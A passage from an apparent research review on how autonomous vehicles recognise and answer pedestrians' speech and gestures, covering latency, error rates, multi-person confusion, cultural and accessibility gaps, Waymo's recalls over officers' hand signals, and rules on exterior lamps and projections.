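| Distance a car travels at 30 km/h | 3.0 m | 3.7 m |
| Word error rate | 7.0% | 2.9% |
| Word error rate with street noise added | 8.0% | 3.4% |

The server processed the speech faster, but the network delay was longer than the time saved. The local result also came from a more powerful computer than the Raspberry Pi in the demonstration. The local speech-to-text time had a standard deviation of 125 ms, so many requests would take closer to half a second in total.

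These times don't include speaking. If "Car, stop" takes 0.8 seconds to say, a car at 30 km/h travels 6.7 m before the woman finishes. It travels another 3.0 m while the carried computer recognises the request. In the team's earlier work, sending a message from a vehicle to a headset took 82 ms, in which the car would travel 0.7 m. Together, these steps use about 10 m of the 23 m available before comfortable braking has to begin. The vehicle also needs time to decide and the woman needs time to read the answer, so the exchange can fit only if she speaks early.

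The word error rate is the number of words the software gets wrong, misses or adds, divided by the number of words spoken. If errors are independent, a rate of 7.0% gives a two-word request about a 14% chance of containing an error, and a five-word request such as "Car, wait for more people" about a 30% chance. Many errors would be harmless, since "car stopped" is still easy to interpret. The researchers don't report how often requests were misunderstood, which would matter more.

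Missing the word "car" is a more serious error because the system ignores the request. The server detected the word in 96.77% of commands and the carried computer in 93.55%. With street noise, the carried computer's rate fell to 87.10%, so it missed about one request in eight. These percentages are consistent with a test of only 31 commands, in which one miss would change the result by about three points.

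The researchers also used a text-to-speech program to read the commands, and mixed in recorded city noise. The tests therefore had no hesitations, wind or people talking over one another. On a standard collection of general speech, the word error rates were 17.3% for the carried computer and 14.7% for the server. People asking a car to stop would use simpler sentences, but they might be frightened or out of breath.

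### Why the vehicle can't wait to be told

A European standard limits the end-to-end delivery time of a collision warning to 300 ms. Both speech configurations exceed that limit before the request has reached the vehicle. Clérigo and colleagues therefore treat speech and gestures as a way to make requests, and leave emergency braking to the vehicle's own sensors.

Faster speech recognition wouldn't change this, because the person would still have to notice the danger and speak. Suppose a vehicle travelling at 30 km/h depended on a pedestrian saying "Car, stop". Even if she began at once, it would travel 9.7 m while she spoke and the system recognised the words, then another 5 m while braking hard. A vehicle that detected her with its own sensors and reacted in half a second would stop in 9 m instead of 15 m.

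Most people near the vehicle won't be wearing a headset, so the vehicle can't treat the absence of a request as a sign that the road is clear. It needs to detect everyone in its path whether or not the radio is working. If it can, a lost or misunderstood request should cause a delay of a few seconds rather than an injury.

Clérigo and colleagues have not yet tested how people behave with the complete system. Their survey respondents imagined a crossing, with no moving vehicle and no time pressure, and the outdoor demonstration involved one person and one vehicle. Nobody knows whether people would cross sooner, trust the vehicle more or step out before the answer arrived. They plan an outdoor experiment to measure crossing and trust, including what happens when the system is slow, refuses a request or makes a mistake. Refusals should be especially informative, because someone who has asked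 aloud for a car to stop may start walking before reading the answer.

### Other systems, with and without a device

A team at Tongji University in Shanghai has also completed an exchange with real vehicles, but between an autonomous vehicle and a human driver. In *Interact, Instruct to Improve* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the driver says what they intend to do, and the autonomous vehicle replies on an external display and adjusts its speed. The vehicles exchange positions by radio, so the driver's car does the job of the pedestrian's headset.

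In one field test at an intersection, the human-driven car arrived first and the autonomous vehicle displayed "I will be Slower". The driver stopped anyway and said "I will be slower". The autonomous vehicle then changed its display to "I will be Faster" and went first, so a spoken sentence ended the kind of standoff that movement alone had failed to resolve.

The system interprets speech with a large language model, which takes 2.6 seconds to respond. At 30 km/h, a car would travel nearly 22 m in that time. To avoid this delay, the researchers run the model in the background to estimate the driver's style and write the message, while a faster program decides whether to speed up or slow down. The faster program bases its decision on the most similar situation in a database of earlier simulated encounters.

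The spoken instructions helped only modestly. In simulations, removing them reduced the share of encounters without a collision or deadlock by an average of 5%, while ignoring differences between drivers reduced it by 15%. The researchers also assumed that drivers would do what they said and that the vehicles knew each other's positions exactly, and neither assumption is safe with pedestrians. *Large Language Model based Interactive Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a related system from the same university that interprets other vehicles' signals and movements and replies in words, but it was tested only in a driving simulator.

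Sun, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *External Human-Machine Interface based on Intent Recognition*, do without a worn device by working out what pedestrians want from how they move. Their system calculates the acceleration that would bring the pedestrian to the point where their paths cross at the same moment as the car:

a = 2(d − vT) ÷ T²

Here T is the time until the car arrives, d is the pedestrian's distance from that point and v is their walking speed. If the car is 23 m away at 30 km/h, T is 2.8 seconds. For a pedestrian 2 m from the point and walking at 1.4 m/s, the value is about −0.5 m/s². They would have to slow down to meet the car, so they will probably go first. At 6 m, the value is about +0.6 m/s², and they will probably let the car pass.

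The software makes a similar calculation for the car and uses both to decide whether a message would help, for instance when both seem to be giving way. In virtual reality, people crossed more efficiently and were less distracted than with a display that came on at a fixed distance. But although the system adapts its message to pedestrians, it gives them no way to ask for anything. The value of a is always positive for somebody standing still, which counts towards letting the car pass, so a woman waiting at the kerb with her palm raised could look like someone who doesn't want to cross.

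Honda's CiKoMa, a small self-driving vehicle, comes closest to a complete exchange using a vehicle's own cameras. It recognises a would-be passenger by a wave and asks questions if several people might be the right one. It can interpret a pointing gesture together with a sentence such as "Go to the vending machine over there". If the passenger picks a dangerous place to stop, it explains the problem and proposes another: "It seems dangerous. Is it OK to stop near the cone?"

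That refusal is better than "no" because it includes a reason and an alternative. But a passenger who has called a vehicle has time for a conversation, and GPS already gives the vehicle the passenger's rough location. Honda gives no error rates. Its public trial in Joso, Japan, carried visitors between a roadside station and a farm with a staff member on board. In an interview that Honda published in 2024, the engineer Hideki Matsunaga said that pedestrians had still moved in unexpected ways during testing. Matsunaga wanted the vehicle to make better use of its light panel and sounds to show people nearby whether it had recognised them.

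### Should anyone need a headset to cross the road?

The obvious objection to the Aveiro system is that pedestrians shouldn't have to buy and wear equipment to be understood by somebody else's car. Clérigo and colleagues acknowledge that the HoloLens 2 is heavy and intrusive, and suggest that smart glasses and a phone could eventually replace it. But pedestrians without the glasses would still have no way to make requests of the car.

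The headset has a microphone near the speaker's mouth, tracks the hand from close up, and shows the reply to the person who made the request. A camera on the vehicle can't easily match this. Tran and colleagues found that AI did poorly at spotting small gestures in ordinary street video.

However, a hand that is 7 or 8 pixels long at 40 m is about 30 pixels long at 10 m and 60 at 5 m. Gestures are most useful in a standoff, where the car has already stopped and neither side will go first. The camera then has a much better view, and the exchange can take several seconds. Vehicle cameras therefore look more promising for settling standoffs than for recognizing requests while an approaching car is still its full stopping distance away, and they would serve everyone who can make a visible gesture.

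The case for carried devices is stronger when the vehicle can't see the pedestrian. In simulations for *A Configurable Simulation Framework for Safety Assessment of Vulnerable Road Users* (2025), radio messages giving people's positions made a vehicle start slowing about a second earlier than its own sensors did, and it avoided a pedestrian it would otherwise have hit. At 30 km/h, a vehicle travels about 8 m in a second. The simulated messages arrived instantly, so real radios would give somewhat less warning.

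Two other projects use devices to warn pedestrians instead, without letting them answer. *ARCAS* (2025) combines roadside laser sensors with augmented-reality headsets that show approaching dangers. *V2P Collision Warnings for Distracted Pedestrians* (2025) compared phone warnings with sounds from a vehicle that, like a tram, could not steer around people. It also lists drawbacks of using phones, including battery use, crowded radio channels and alerts that disturb people who aren't crossing.

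A phone that reports its owner's position could help a car slow down for a pedestrian behind a parked van, without the pedestrian having to ask. Once the pedestrian steps into view, the car can use its cameras to look for a gesture.

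## What happens with several people, other customs or people who cannot gesture?

A car that can respond to one person's raised hand may still meet several people who want different things. Suppose it is driving at 30 km/h down a narrow one-way street and is 17 m from a crossing, so it has to brake now to stop comfortably. A woman on one kerb waves it on while a man steps into the road from the opposite kerb. A human driver is following 1.5 seconds behind.

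| Who | What they need to know |
|---|---|
| First car | Whether the woman is waving to it or to the man |
| Man | Whether the car is stopping for him, and whether the woman is beckoning him over |
| Woman | Whether the car has understood her, and why it is stopping anyway |
| Second driver | Why the car in front is braking |

The first car has no time to find out whom the wave is for, but it can choose a response without knowing.

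| What the signals mean | If the car drives on | If the car stops |
|---|---|---|
| The woman is letting the car go, and the man is crossing | It may hit the man | The woman waits a few seconds longer |
| The woman is beckoning the man, who is crossing to join her | It may hit the man | He reaches her |
| The woman is waving to a friend, and both people want to cross | It may hit either of them | Both cross |
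| The woman is letting the car go, and the man has stepped down only to see past a van | It probably gets through | It loses a few seconds |

Stopping is safe in all four cases. The woman can give up her own turn but not the man's, so her wave wouldn't justify the car driving on even if she clearly meant it.

The first car should brake early and gently because a second driver has to stop behind it. If the first car brakes at 2 m/s² and the second driver takes a second to react, the second car must brake at about 1.6 m/s² to avoid hitting it. If the first car brakes at 7 m/s², the second must brake at 3.8 m/s². If the first car spent one second interpreting the wave, it would have only 9 m left to stop in and would have to brake almost twice as hard as it would without the delay.

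The display should read STOPPING, because the woman, who has just declined to cross, would also see WALK. Once the man is clear, the car can take her wave into account again, but she may have followed him. *Scoping Out the Scalability Issues of Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction* (Tran, Parker and Tomitsch, 2024) describes a study on public roads in which most people crossing in a group did not check the traffic if somebody was already on the crosswalk. *The Adaptability and Challenges of Autonomous Vehicles to Pedestrians in Urban China* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2020) cites a count of 3,460 pedestrians in Yulin, in which 29.8% of those in groups ran red lights, compared with 23.3% of those alone.

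### Messages that reach the wrong person

The problem researchers raise most often about busy streets is that pedestrians may not know whom a vehicle's message is for. Of the 54 papers in the review by Tran and colleagues, 30 raised it, although only 16 had tested a display with several vehicles or pedestrians. In one experiment, a light that showed the vehicle was yielding made people more willing to cross even when the vehicle was yielding to somebody else. In another, most participants noticed the light but did not assume it was for them, even though nobody else was there.

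A car can also slow down for something other than a pedestrian. Lee, Sidorov and colleagues (2024), in *Hello, is it me you’re Stopping for?*, put 30 people in a virtual street with cars queuing at a red light 34 m to their left. Two more cars approached from the right at 30 mph (48 km/h), and participants could cross between them. The second car always slowed, stopping 3 m short of the participant in 80% of trials and rolling past to join the queue in the rest.

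In separate blocks, the car showed no signal, slowly pulsed a light band or flashed its headlights. Both signals came on whenever the car began to slow, whatever the reason, and nobody explained them. The first two columns of figures show how often people crossed while the car was between 6 and 39 m away, when its purpose was hardest to judge.

| Display | Crossed, car yielding | Crossed, car joining the queue | Collisions, car joining the queue |
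|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 11% | 2 |
| Light band | 21% | 7% | 1 |
| Flashing headlights | 34% | 17% | 11 |

People could partly tell from the car's motion whether it was stopping for them. Flashing headlights made them more willing to cross whether or not it was, probably because British drivers commonly flash to mean "after you", although the Highway Code doesn't allow it. People are more easily persuaded by a signal they already understand, which makes it more dangerous when the wrong person sees it.

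All 14 collisions involved only five participants, and the researchers excluded another whom the car hit in 17 of 18 queue trials. The simulated car also kept to its planned braking when somebody stepped out, which a real car shouldn't do. Thirteen of the collisions happened in the first two of the three blocks, and participants grew more cautious with practice. The design lesson still seems sound: a car should not signal that it is yielding merely because it is slowing down.

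### When the passenger waves

An autonomous vehicle may also have a person inside whose hands contradict its display. In *User Gesticulation Inside an Automated Vehicle with External Communication can Cause Confusion*, Colley, Wankmüller and colleagues showed 59 Americans online videos of a real car slowing to a stop. The car displayed "Stopping", "Cross" or nothing, while the person inside sat still, waved or held up a hand to signal stop. The introduction told participants that the vehicle steered, braked and accelerated itself, and that passengers could be doing anything.

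| Passenger's hands | Would cross as the car approached | Would cross once it had stopped |
|---|---|---|
| No gesture | 28% | 93% |
| Wave | 40% | 98% |
| Stop | 22% | 77% |

When a passenger with no control over the car held up a hand, about a quarter of the answers were refusals to cross in front of the stationary vehicle. One participant said of the passenger, "He appears to be ordering the pedestrian to stop". People attributed more control to the passenger when the passenger sat in the driver's seat.

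The most confusing combination was a stop gesture with the word "Cross". "Stopping" caused less confusion, presumably because a car can be stopping while somebody inside holds up a hand, whereas "Cross" contradicts a raised palm. This is another reason to prefer status messages.

Colley and colleagues suggest one-way mirror glass, windows that turn partly opaque when a passenger moves oddly, or a display covering the windscreen. They also suggest warning passengers about their gestures, which is cheaper, but passengers have to remember the warning, so hiding them looks more reliable. We can't tell from the study how much this matters, because nobody knows how often passengers will make such gestures, and the participants were watching videos at no risk.

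### Aiming a reply at one person

Several remedies could make it clearer whom a message is for.

| Remedy | How it identifies the addressee | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Directional light, sound or projection | The vehicle aims at one person or marks where it will stop | Precise tracking, and more clutter with every vehicle |
| Linked displays | One vehicle gives a message that covers all the lanes | Radio links that can fail, and agreement between manufacturers |
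| Phone or headset | The message appears on one person's device | Price, privacy and the exclusion of people without a device |
| Kerb lights or roadside signals | People see the signal beside them | Construction, maintenance and vandalism |

Directional displays suit ordinary streets because they need no other equipment. *Towards Adaptive External Communication in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes a prototype by Pennycooke that tracks people's bodies and gives individuals spoken instructions through directional audio, though it assumes the vehicle is stationary. Aiming gets harder with distance because the angle between people shrinks. Two people standing 1 m apart are separated by 11° when seen from a car 5 m away, but by only 3° from 20 m. Directional displays therefore seem better suited to standoffs than to an approaching car.

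A fuller test of linked displays produced discouraging results. In *Exploring the Impact of Interconnected External Interfaces in Autonomous Vehicles*, Tran, Parker and colleagues (2024) had 32 people cross a two-lane virtual street. An unlinked car projected a green crosswalk as soon as it stopped, while a linked car projected a red one until the other lane was also safe, then turned it green.

There were 7 collisions with no display, 10 with unlinked displays and 12 with linked ones, in 96 trials each. The differences weren't significant, and 13 of the 29 collisions happened because people misjudged distance, partly due to the headset. But three people walked into traffic because they thought an unlinked car's green crosswalk applied to the whole street. The red crosswalk also confused people, as some refused to cross at all and others crossed because they saw a crosswalk. People felt safer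 with either kind of display than with none, which is worrying because neither reduced collisions.

Personal devices can give each person a different message, but in one study reviewed by Tran and colleagues, pedestrians found the message "I can see you" more reliable when it came from the vehicle than from a phone.

Roadside signals would handle the opening example best, because lights in each kerb could signal the man to cross and show the woman that the car was waiting. *ROBOPOL* (2025) tested a related idea, a roadside robot that communicated with connected vehicles and told pedestrians when to wait or cross. It was a proof of concept on a low-speed road managed by a research institute. A city that can afford to install and maintain such equipment could often install a traffic light instead, so vehicles will still need a way to communicate with people where there is neither.

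### Gestures that change meaning

A recogniser trained in one country can identify a gesture's shape correctly elsewhere and still get its meaning wrong. Americans cross their fingers for luck, but the same gesture is obscene in Vietnam. In Greece, pushing an open palm with spread fingers towards somebody is an insult. Chang and colleagues displayed a palm on their virtual car as one of its refusals, which some Greek pedestrians might find insulting. Japanese children learn to cross with a hand raised, and a car that mistook this for a thank-you might treat the exchange as over.

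*Mind the Gesture* (2025) found that AI models often default to American meanings. When the researchers described a gesture by its use in the United States and asked what would suit another country, language models suggested an offensive gesture between 19% and 69% of the time. Most of the models that also process images did so in 83% to 91% of cases. The test used gestures chosen because they offend somebody and models that are now old, so the percentages are weak evidence of how a current vehicle would perform. But the results show why a confidence score isn't enough, because a model can identify a raised thumb with near-total confidence and still be wrong about what the person wants.

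People also rely on signals more in some countries than in others. Lee and colleagues cite research in which British drivers relied heavily on turn indicators to judge what another driver would do, while Malaysian drivers, who are used to unreliable indicators, paid more attention to how the car moved. *Teaching Cars How to Speak Human*, a thesis that compared seven kinds of interface in China, Germany and the United States, concludes that external interfaces need to adapt to local culture.

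Movement may be easier than gestures to interpret across countries. *Predicting Pedestrian Crossing Behavior in Germany and Japan* (2024), a simulator study, found that one type of model predicted people's paths well and transferred well between the two countries. Nationality is also a crude guide to how people cross. A comparison by Alam found similar crossing times in Belgium and India, despite their different roads.

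A vehicle could use one model to recognise a gesture's shape and a local list to look up its meaning. The list would fail with tourists, who use gestures from their own countries. If a movement means "go ahead" in one country and something else in another, the vehicle should wait for more evidence before moving off.

### People whom the designs leave out

Most external interfaces work only if a pedestrian can see them. Colley, Walch and colleagues, in *Including People with Impairments from the Start*, reviewed 29 publications from 2014 to 2019 and found that they focused strongly on visual cues for adults without disabilities. *Accessible Automated Automotive Workshop Series (A3WS)* (2022) describes children, older adults and disabled people as largely under-represented in the research.

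A blind pedestrian can raise a hand but can't see the answer, so the vehicle needs to reply with sound. Sound works less well when several vehicles reply at once. In a virtual-reality study described by Tran and colleagues, two cars spoke to pedestrians, and some participants heard only one message or an echo when the cars arrived together. A single vehicle could speak for all of them, but participants were unfamiliar with connected vehicles and hesitated to trust it.

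Johannes Gutenberg University Mainz's *Vision-impaired individuals estimate the arrival time of approaching vehicles surprisingly accurately* (2025) reports that people with age-related macular degeneration, which damages central vision, estimated a car's arrival time about as accurately as people with normal vision. They might still be unable to read a word on its bumper, so braking early could be a better way for the car to answer them than displaying text.

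Deaf people may not hear a car's spoken replies, and background noise can mask speech for everybody. In *Exploring the Impacts of Background Noise on Auditory Stimuli of Audio-Visual eHMIs*, Xu, Hajiseyedjavadi and colleagues (2026) tested bells and speech alongside a visual display, in quiet and loud streets, with 25 hearing and 11 deaf or hard-of-hearing people. The two groups' experiences of crossing differed significantly. Sign language also makes gesture recognition harder, because people signing to each other at the kerb make many hand movements that aren't meant for the car.

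Even when wheelchair users can gesture, a vehicle may not recognise the gesture. *WheelPose* (2024) found that pose-estimation software often performed well when wheelchair users faced the camera but failed when they turned away and the chair hid part of the body. The Leeds gesture classifier measures every joint's position from the hips, so an error in locating the hips would distort all the other positions. It also relies heavily on the left hand, which may be operating the wheelchair's joystick.

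Asha, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Co-Designing Interactions between Pedestrians in Wheelchairs and Autonomous Vehicles*, spent five weeks designing interfaces with a member of their own team who uses a powered wheelchair. They placed prototypes on the vehicle, the wheelchair and the street, and tried them in virtual reality. The study pointed out that other pedestrians and roadside objects can block a seated person's view of a display, which standing designers can easily miss. An earlier study by the same group, *Views from the Wheelchair* (2020), also pointed to visual interfaces, changes to the chair and better use of the street. One co-designer can reveal problems such as a blocked view, but can't represent everyone who uses a wheelchair.

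*Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) found that the leading detectors of the time performed clearly worse on children than on adults. Newer detectors may have improved, but children's smaller size still makes them harder to detect. In the camera image described earlier, an adult 40 m away is 70 pixels tall, while a child of 1.1 m is about 46. Children are also more likely to wave at a car for fun, which is another reason the car should not move off because of a wave alone.

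### People who make no gesture

Whether a gesture system disadvantages people who can't use it depends on how the vehicle interprets the absence of a gesture. Suppose half of the people at a kerb want to cross, and 2% of the others make a movement that looks like a request. If only 3% of those who want to cross raise a hand, the chance that someone who doesn't gesture wants to cross is still about 50%. If 70% raise a hand, that chance falls to 23%.

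A man who can't lift his arms is as likely to want to cross as he was before his neighbours started waving, but their waving has more than halved the vehicle's estimate of that likelihood. A model trained on ordinary street video could learn this pattern without anybody intending it. The disadvantage would grow as more people used the system.

The vehicle can avoid disadvantaging people who do not gesture by letting a gesture raise its estimate that someone wants to cross, but never letting the lack of one lower it. It would then sometimes stop for people who were only waiting for a friend. It should also accept other requests, such as a spoken one or several seconds spent facing the road at a dropped kerb. Epke and colleagues' rule of yielding only to a raised hand would be unfair on a street to people who cannot raise one.

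Gestures could also help some disabled people. A wheelchair user can't put one foot on the road to see whether a driver will stop and then pull it back, but a hand signal that vehicles reliably answered would let them ask to cross while staying on the pavement. People who can neither gesture nor edge forward would gain nothing from it, so a street trial should compare how long they wait before and after vehicles begin responding to gestures.

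## What do driverless vehicles on public roads do now, and what do the rules allow?

A street trial like that would need vehicles that answer pedestrians' gestures, and driverless taxis don't appear to do so yet. For the industry part of their review, Tran and colleagues searched the official sites and press coverage of 47 companies for external signals. They describe no vehicle in service that replies to a pedestrian's wave or raised hand.

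| Company | How its vehicles signal | What a pedestrian can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Roof display and several sounds | That the car has detected somebody crossing, or that a passenger is getting in or out |
| Zoox | Coloured lights and ordinary indicators | Mostly what they could learn from any car's lights |
| Baidu Apollo and Pony.ai | Motion | Whether the car is slowing |
| WeRide | An ordinary horn, used as local drivers use theirs | That the vehicle wants their attention |
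| Navya and Drive.ai | Text, symbols and emoji, sometimes with sound | Whatever the message says |

Waymo has added its signals in stages. In 2020 its cars had a lit dome on the roof that showed an identifier so riders could find the right car. By 2023 the dome could also show yellow and green icons, which warn that a pedestrian is crossing or that somebody is getting in or out. Waymo also introduced messages telling cyclists that a door was about to open, audio alerts for emergency workers, and a melody that helps riders with low vision find their car. In 2025 it added the reversing beeps that the law requires.

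Only the identifier and the melody are meant for passengers. Of the signals for people outside the car, the crossing icon comes closest to an acknowledgement, since a pedestrian who sees it light up as she steps out can infer that the car has detected somebody. But it would look the same whether or not she had raised a hand. In the narrow street described earlier, the icon might be more useful to the second driver, who wants to know why the car in front is braking.

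Baidu and Pony.ai rely mainly on how their cars move to communicate with pedestrians. Tran and colleagues found no public documentation that either company widely uses an external interface. Pedestrians get roughly the same information from these cars as from a human-driven car whose driver they can't see.

A list of displays is a poor guide to what the software can recognise, because a car could brake for a raised palm without displaying anything. In November 2026 Waymo recalled its cars for not obeying one kind of hand signal for long enough, so they clearly respond to that signal.

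### An officer disappears from view

Waymo filed two recalls with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, on 19 November. One concerned closed freeway lanes and the other concerned intersections where a person directs traffic by hand. Each seems to cover Waymo's whole US fleet of 4,488 vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

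Waymo vehicles with software older than an update of 17 September 2026 could stop for an officer's hand signal and then enter the intersection without permission, according to 界面's *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车，因车辆可能无法遵守交警手势停车* (2026), a Chinese news report on NHTSA's notice. The figure of 4,488 counts every vehicle that had the old software, so it doesn't measure how often the failure happened.

The recall followed a collision. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that a Waymo car had been following an officer's directions when something briefly obstructed the officer. Waymo finished updating the fleet on 6 November, 13 days before it filed the recall. The update is meant to make the cars respond better to manual commands from police and other emergency personnel, but Claims Journal doesn't explain how the software changed.

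If the car stopped when the officer signalled, it had probably recognised the gesture. It then failed to keep treating the order as valid when the officer was out of sight. A 12 m bus passing between the car and the officer at 10 km/h would hide the officer for about 4.3 seconds. If the software discards an instruction after three seconds without detecting the person who gave it, the car can set off while the officer is still holding up a hand behind the bus.

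### Orders and requests

An officer's raised palm can look like a pedestrian's, but a vehicle has to treat it differently.

| | Officer directing traffic | Pedestrian asking to cross |
|---|---|---|
| Can the vehicle refuse? | No | Yes, if it may properly go first and can do so safely |
| Does the signal override a traffic light? | Yes | No |
| Whom is it for? | Often a whole queue of traffic | Usually one vehicle |
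| When does it end? | When the officer releases the traffic | When the person has crossed or given up |
| What if the person disappears from view? | Stay stopped | Stay slow until it is clear that they aren't stepping out |

The fourth row is the most relevant to the recall. A car that slows for an unclear "stop" gesture from the pavement can reasonably move on after a few seconds if nobody crosses and the way is clear. If it applied the same time limit to an officer's signal, it would repeat the failure that led Waymo to recall its cars. The car therefore has to work out who is signalling before it decides how long the signal applies.

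A driverless car may fail to follow an order if it mistakes a police officer for a pedestrian, or drive through a red light because a stranger waved if it mistakes a pedestrian for an officer. Both mistakes are dangerous. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan raises the second possibility, asking what a driverless taxi should do if the person directing traffic isn't a police officer. Sometimes the car should obey such a person, for example when a passer-by keeps cars away from a crash before the police arrive.

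Tsipursky (2026) argues in *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules* that manufacturers should have to specify when someone with legitimate authority can override a vehicle's normal behaviour, and what the vehicle does when its confidence drops. Tsipursky would also limit what remote helpers can authorise when a car is stuck. An ordinary pedestrian's request is easier to accommodate because it needs no authority. The pedestrian can only ask for something the vehicle could lawfully have done anyway.

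The recall is weak evidence about how well Waymo's cars interpret pedestrians' gestures. Officers are easier to interpret in most respects, since they usually wear a uniform, stand where every driver can see them and make large gestures that they hold or repeat. A car could obey every officer and still miss pedestrians like those GPT-4o missed in dashcam video, who were raising a hand to the waist or gesturing with a shopping bag.

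The problem of losing sight of somebody does apply to pedestrians. A man who raises a hand and then walks behind a parked van still wants to cross. If the car keeps no record of him, it has to detect his intention again when he reappears, and by then it may be too close to brake comfortably.

### Updates that didn't settle the matter

Waymo has had a similar problem with school buses, which American drivers must stop for when the red lights are flashing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes Waymo vehicles that stopped or were stopping for a bus, then proceeded before the bus had switched off its lights or retracted its stop arm.

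By the time of that report, every affected vehicle had the new software. Claims Journal reports that NHTSA still opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the software had worked, because most of the known violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the update. This is a reason to be cautious about the hand-signal update, which Waymo has installed on its whole fleet. Only further driving at intersections with officers can show whether that update works.

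The freeway problem also came back. In June 2026 Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles because the software might let them enter a closed construction zone on a freeway, according to a letter from NHTSA (2026). NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible causes: the software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or it failed to recognise the construction zone. Rivers reports eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. None caused a collision or an injury. California barred the cars from its freeways, and Waymo then stopped freeway trips across the country. The company is still working on a permanent remedy.

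In one freeway incident, police gave an order through the movement of a patrol car, without a hand signal. They were running a rolling roadblock, in which a patrol car with its lights on weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back. A Waymo car tried to overtake and drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked it. Hogan had also been confused by a first encounter with this manoeuvre, but slowed down and stayed behind, reasoning that an officer swerving with lights flashing didn't want to be overtaken.

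Hogan calls driving "a social behavior" and expects companies to learn its unwritten rules through successive recalls. That may work for officers and roadblocks, where a failure is conspicuous and a regulator hears about it. It is less likely to work for pedestrians, because nobody files a report when a car ignores a woman's raised hand and drives safely past.

### Six publications on gestures and requests

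Researchers have paid little attention to this side of the exchange either. Tran and colleagues searched four databases in July 2025, which gave them 2,400 records. They kept 512 and added 108 from the reference lists of reviews. Of the resulting 620 publications, 563 were mainly about external interfaces. The review's topic chart includes these counts:

| Topic | Publications |
|---|---|
| Lights | 163 |
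| Displays | 153 |
| What the message should convey | 89 |
| The vehicle's own motion | 88 |
| Several pedestrians or vehicles at once | 43 |
| Addressing a particular person | 13 |
| Real deployments or on-road testing | 10 |
| Gestures and explicit requests to the vehicle | 6 |

About 1% of the 563 publications therefore cover gestures or requests, and there are 27 times as many on lights as on asking a vehicle for something. Pedestrians appear in 424 publications, while construction workers and first responders, whose directions a vehicle may have to obey, appear in three. Yet in July 2026, according to Tsipursky, NHTSA warned that it had found a pattern of driverless vehicles interfering with police and other first responders.

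The count of six understates how much work exists on gestures. The reviewers searched for terms such as "external communication" and "eHMI", and they excluded preprints and theses. That search would usually miss a computer-vision paper on classifying a raised hand, because such a paper isn't about displays. The people who design replies and the people who build gesture recognisers probably work mostly separately, which would help explain why so few systems combine replies with gesture recognition.

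Tran and colleagues compared 55 earlier reviews and taxonomies and found broad agreement that pedestrians and driverless vehicles need some way to interact, that messages should be easy to understand, and that a vehicle should describe itself instead of instructing people. They also found broad agreement that pedestrians should feel acknowledged, as they do when a driver makes eye contact. A display that comes on for everybody is a weak substitute for a driver's nod, yet hardly any of the studies in the topic chart let the pedestrian start the exchange.

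Researchers disagree about nearly everything that a manufacturer would have to choose:

- **Whether a display is needed at all.** Reviewers are still divided over whether motion is enough.
- **Which channel to use.** Bad weather and strong light make displays hard to see, noise drowns out sounds, and vibration requires pedestrians to carry a device.
- **How to encode the message.** People have to learn what an abstract light means, whereas text depends on their language.
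- **What to convey first.** Studies often favour showing what the vehicle intends over showing that it has detected somebody, but not always.

Part of the disagreement comes from the methods. Tran and colleagues cite a review by Rouchitsas and Alm, which found that virtual-reality studies tend to give clear results in favour of displays, while studies with physical prototypes or hidden drivers give more mixed results. Tran and colleagues decided against pooling the results statistically because studies often used the same name for different measurements. The areas of agreement are therefore closer to shared expert opinion than to a measured effect, and several of the reviews may rest on the same experiments.

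### What reaches the street

Tran and colleagues also counted 7 patents, 31 concept designs and 14 deployments. The deployments are not later versions of the concept designs, so the counts don't show how many concepts reached the road. Four of the 14 deployments are delivery robots. The other ten are for passenger vehicles and seem to come from only seven companies, because Waymo has four entries. Two of the seven, Baidu and Pony.ai, rely mainly on motion. The other five use some external signal besides movement, which in WeRide's case is an ordinary horn.

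Carmakers' more ambitious ideas have largely remained concepts, including projected crosswalks, sounds aimed at one pedestrian, headlamps that look like eyes and a front grille that smiles. The review describes no passenger vehicle in service that projects messages onto the road, although 37 publications study projection. Delivery robots are more expressive, and some have eyes or emoji. They move slowly and mostly on pavements, so a misunderstood expression does less harm.

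Even the patents mostly cover announcements. Google's 2013 filing follows the same detect, decide and notify steps as the Nottingham car. Patents from Lyft and Uber adapt the message to where a person is and what they are doing. The vehicle's response depends most directly on the pedestrian in a General Motors patent, but that patent concerns people who behave aggressively towards the vehicle. Depending on the risk, the car could give warnings, take another route or notify the authorities.

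Cost and reliability partly explain this narrowing, and a manufacturer gains little from being the only one whose cars respond to a raised hand. But the law rules out many of the options regardless of these considerations.

### Lamps, colours and projections

In the United States, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 108 (FMVSS 108) restricts the colour, position and brightness of a vehicle's exterior lamps, and how they switch on and off. Canada has a similar standard. Legislators wrote these rules so that drivers everywhere would recognise brake lights and indicators, long before anyone wanted cars to respond to pedestrians. The rules still apply to new lamps meant to show pedestrians that the car has detected them.

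Countries that apply United Nations Regulation No. 149 limit projections more strictly. The regulation allows a vehicle to project only white symbols onto the road, but doesn't specify their shapes. Nguyen and colleagues' red, yellow and green patterns would break that rule, as would the red and green crosswalks in the two-lane experiment. A designer could project both designs in white, but would then need shape or movement to distinguish "wait" from "cross".

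Rules for traffic signs also indirectly limit what a car can display. The US manual on traffic-control devices sets the colours and symbols for roadside signs and signals. If a car displayed the same walking figure as a traffic light, a pedestrian might mistake it for a traffic signal and assume that the other lanes had stopped too.

The standards haven't settled how large the letters on a vehicle should be for pedestrians to read them. Designers have borrowed ISO 9241-303, a standard for electronic displays, but experts dispute whether it suits text read from across a street. If each letter has to span a third of a degree to be comfortable to read, it would need to be 3 cm tall at 5 m, 13 cm at 23 m and 23 cm at 40 m. A short word on the bumper could have 13 cm letters, but a sentence on a small roof display could not. Text is therefore another reply that works best once the car is close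 and nearly stationary.

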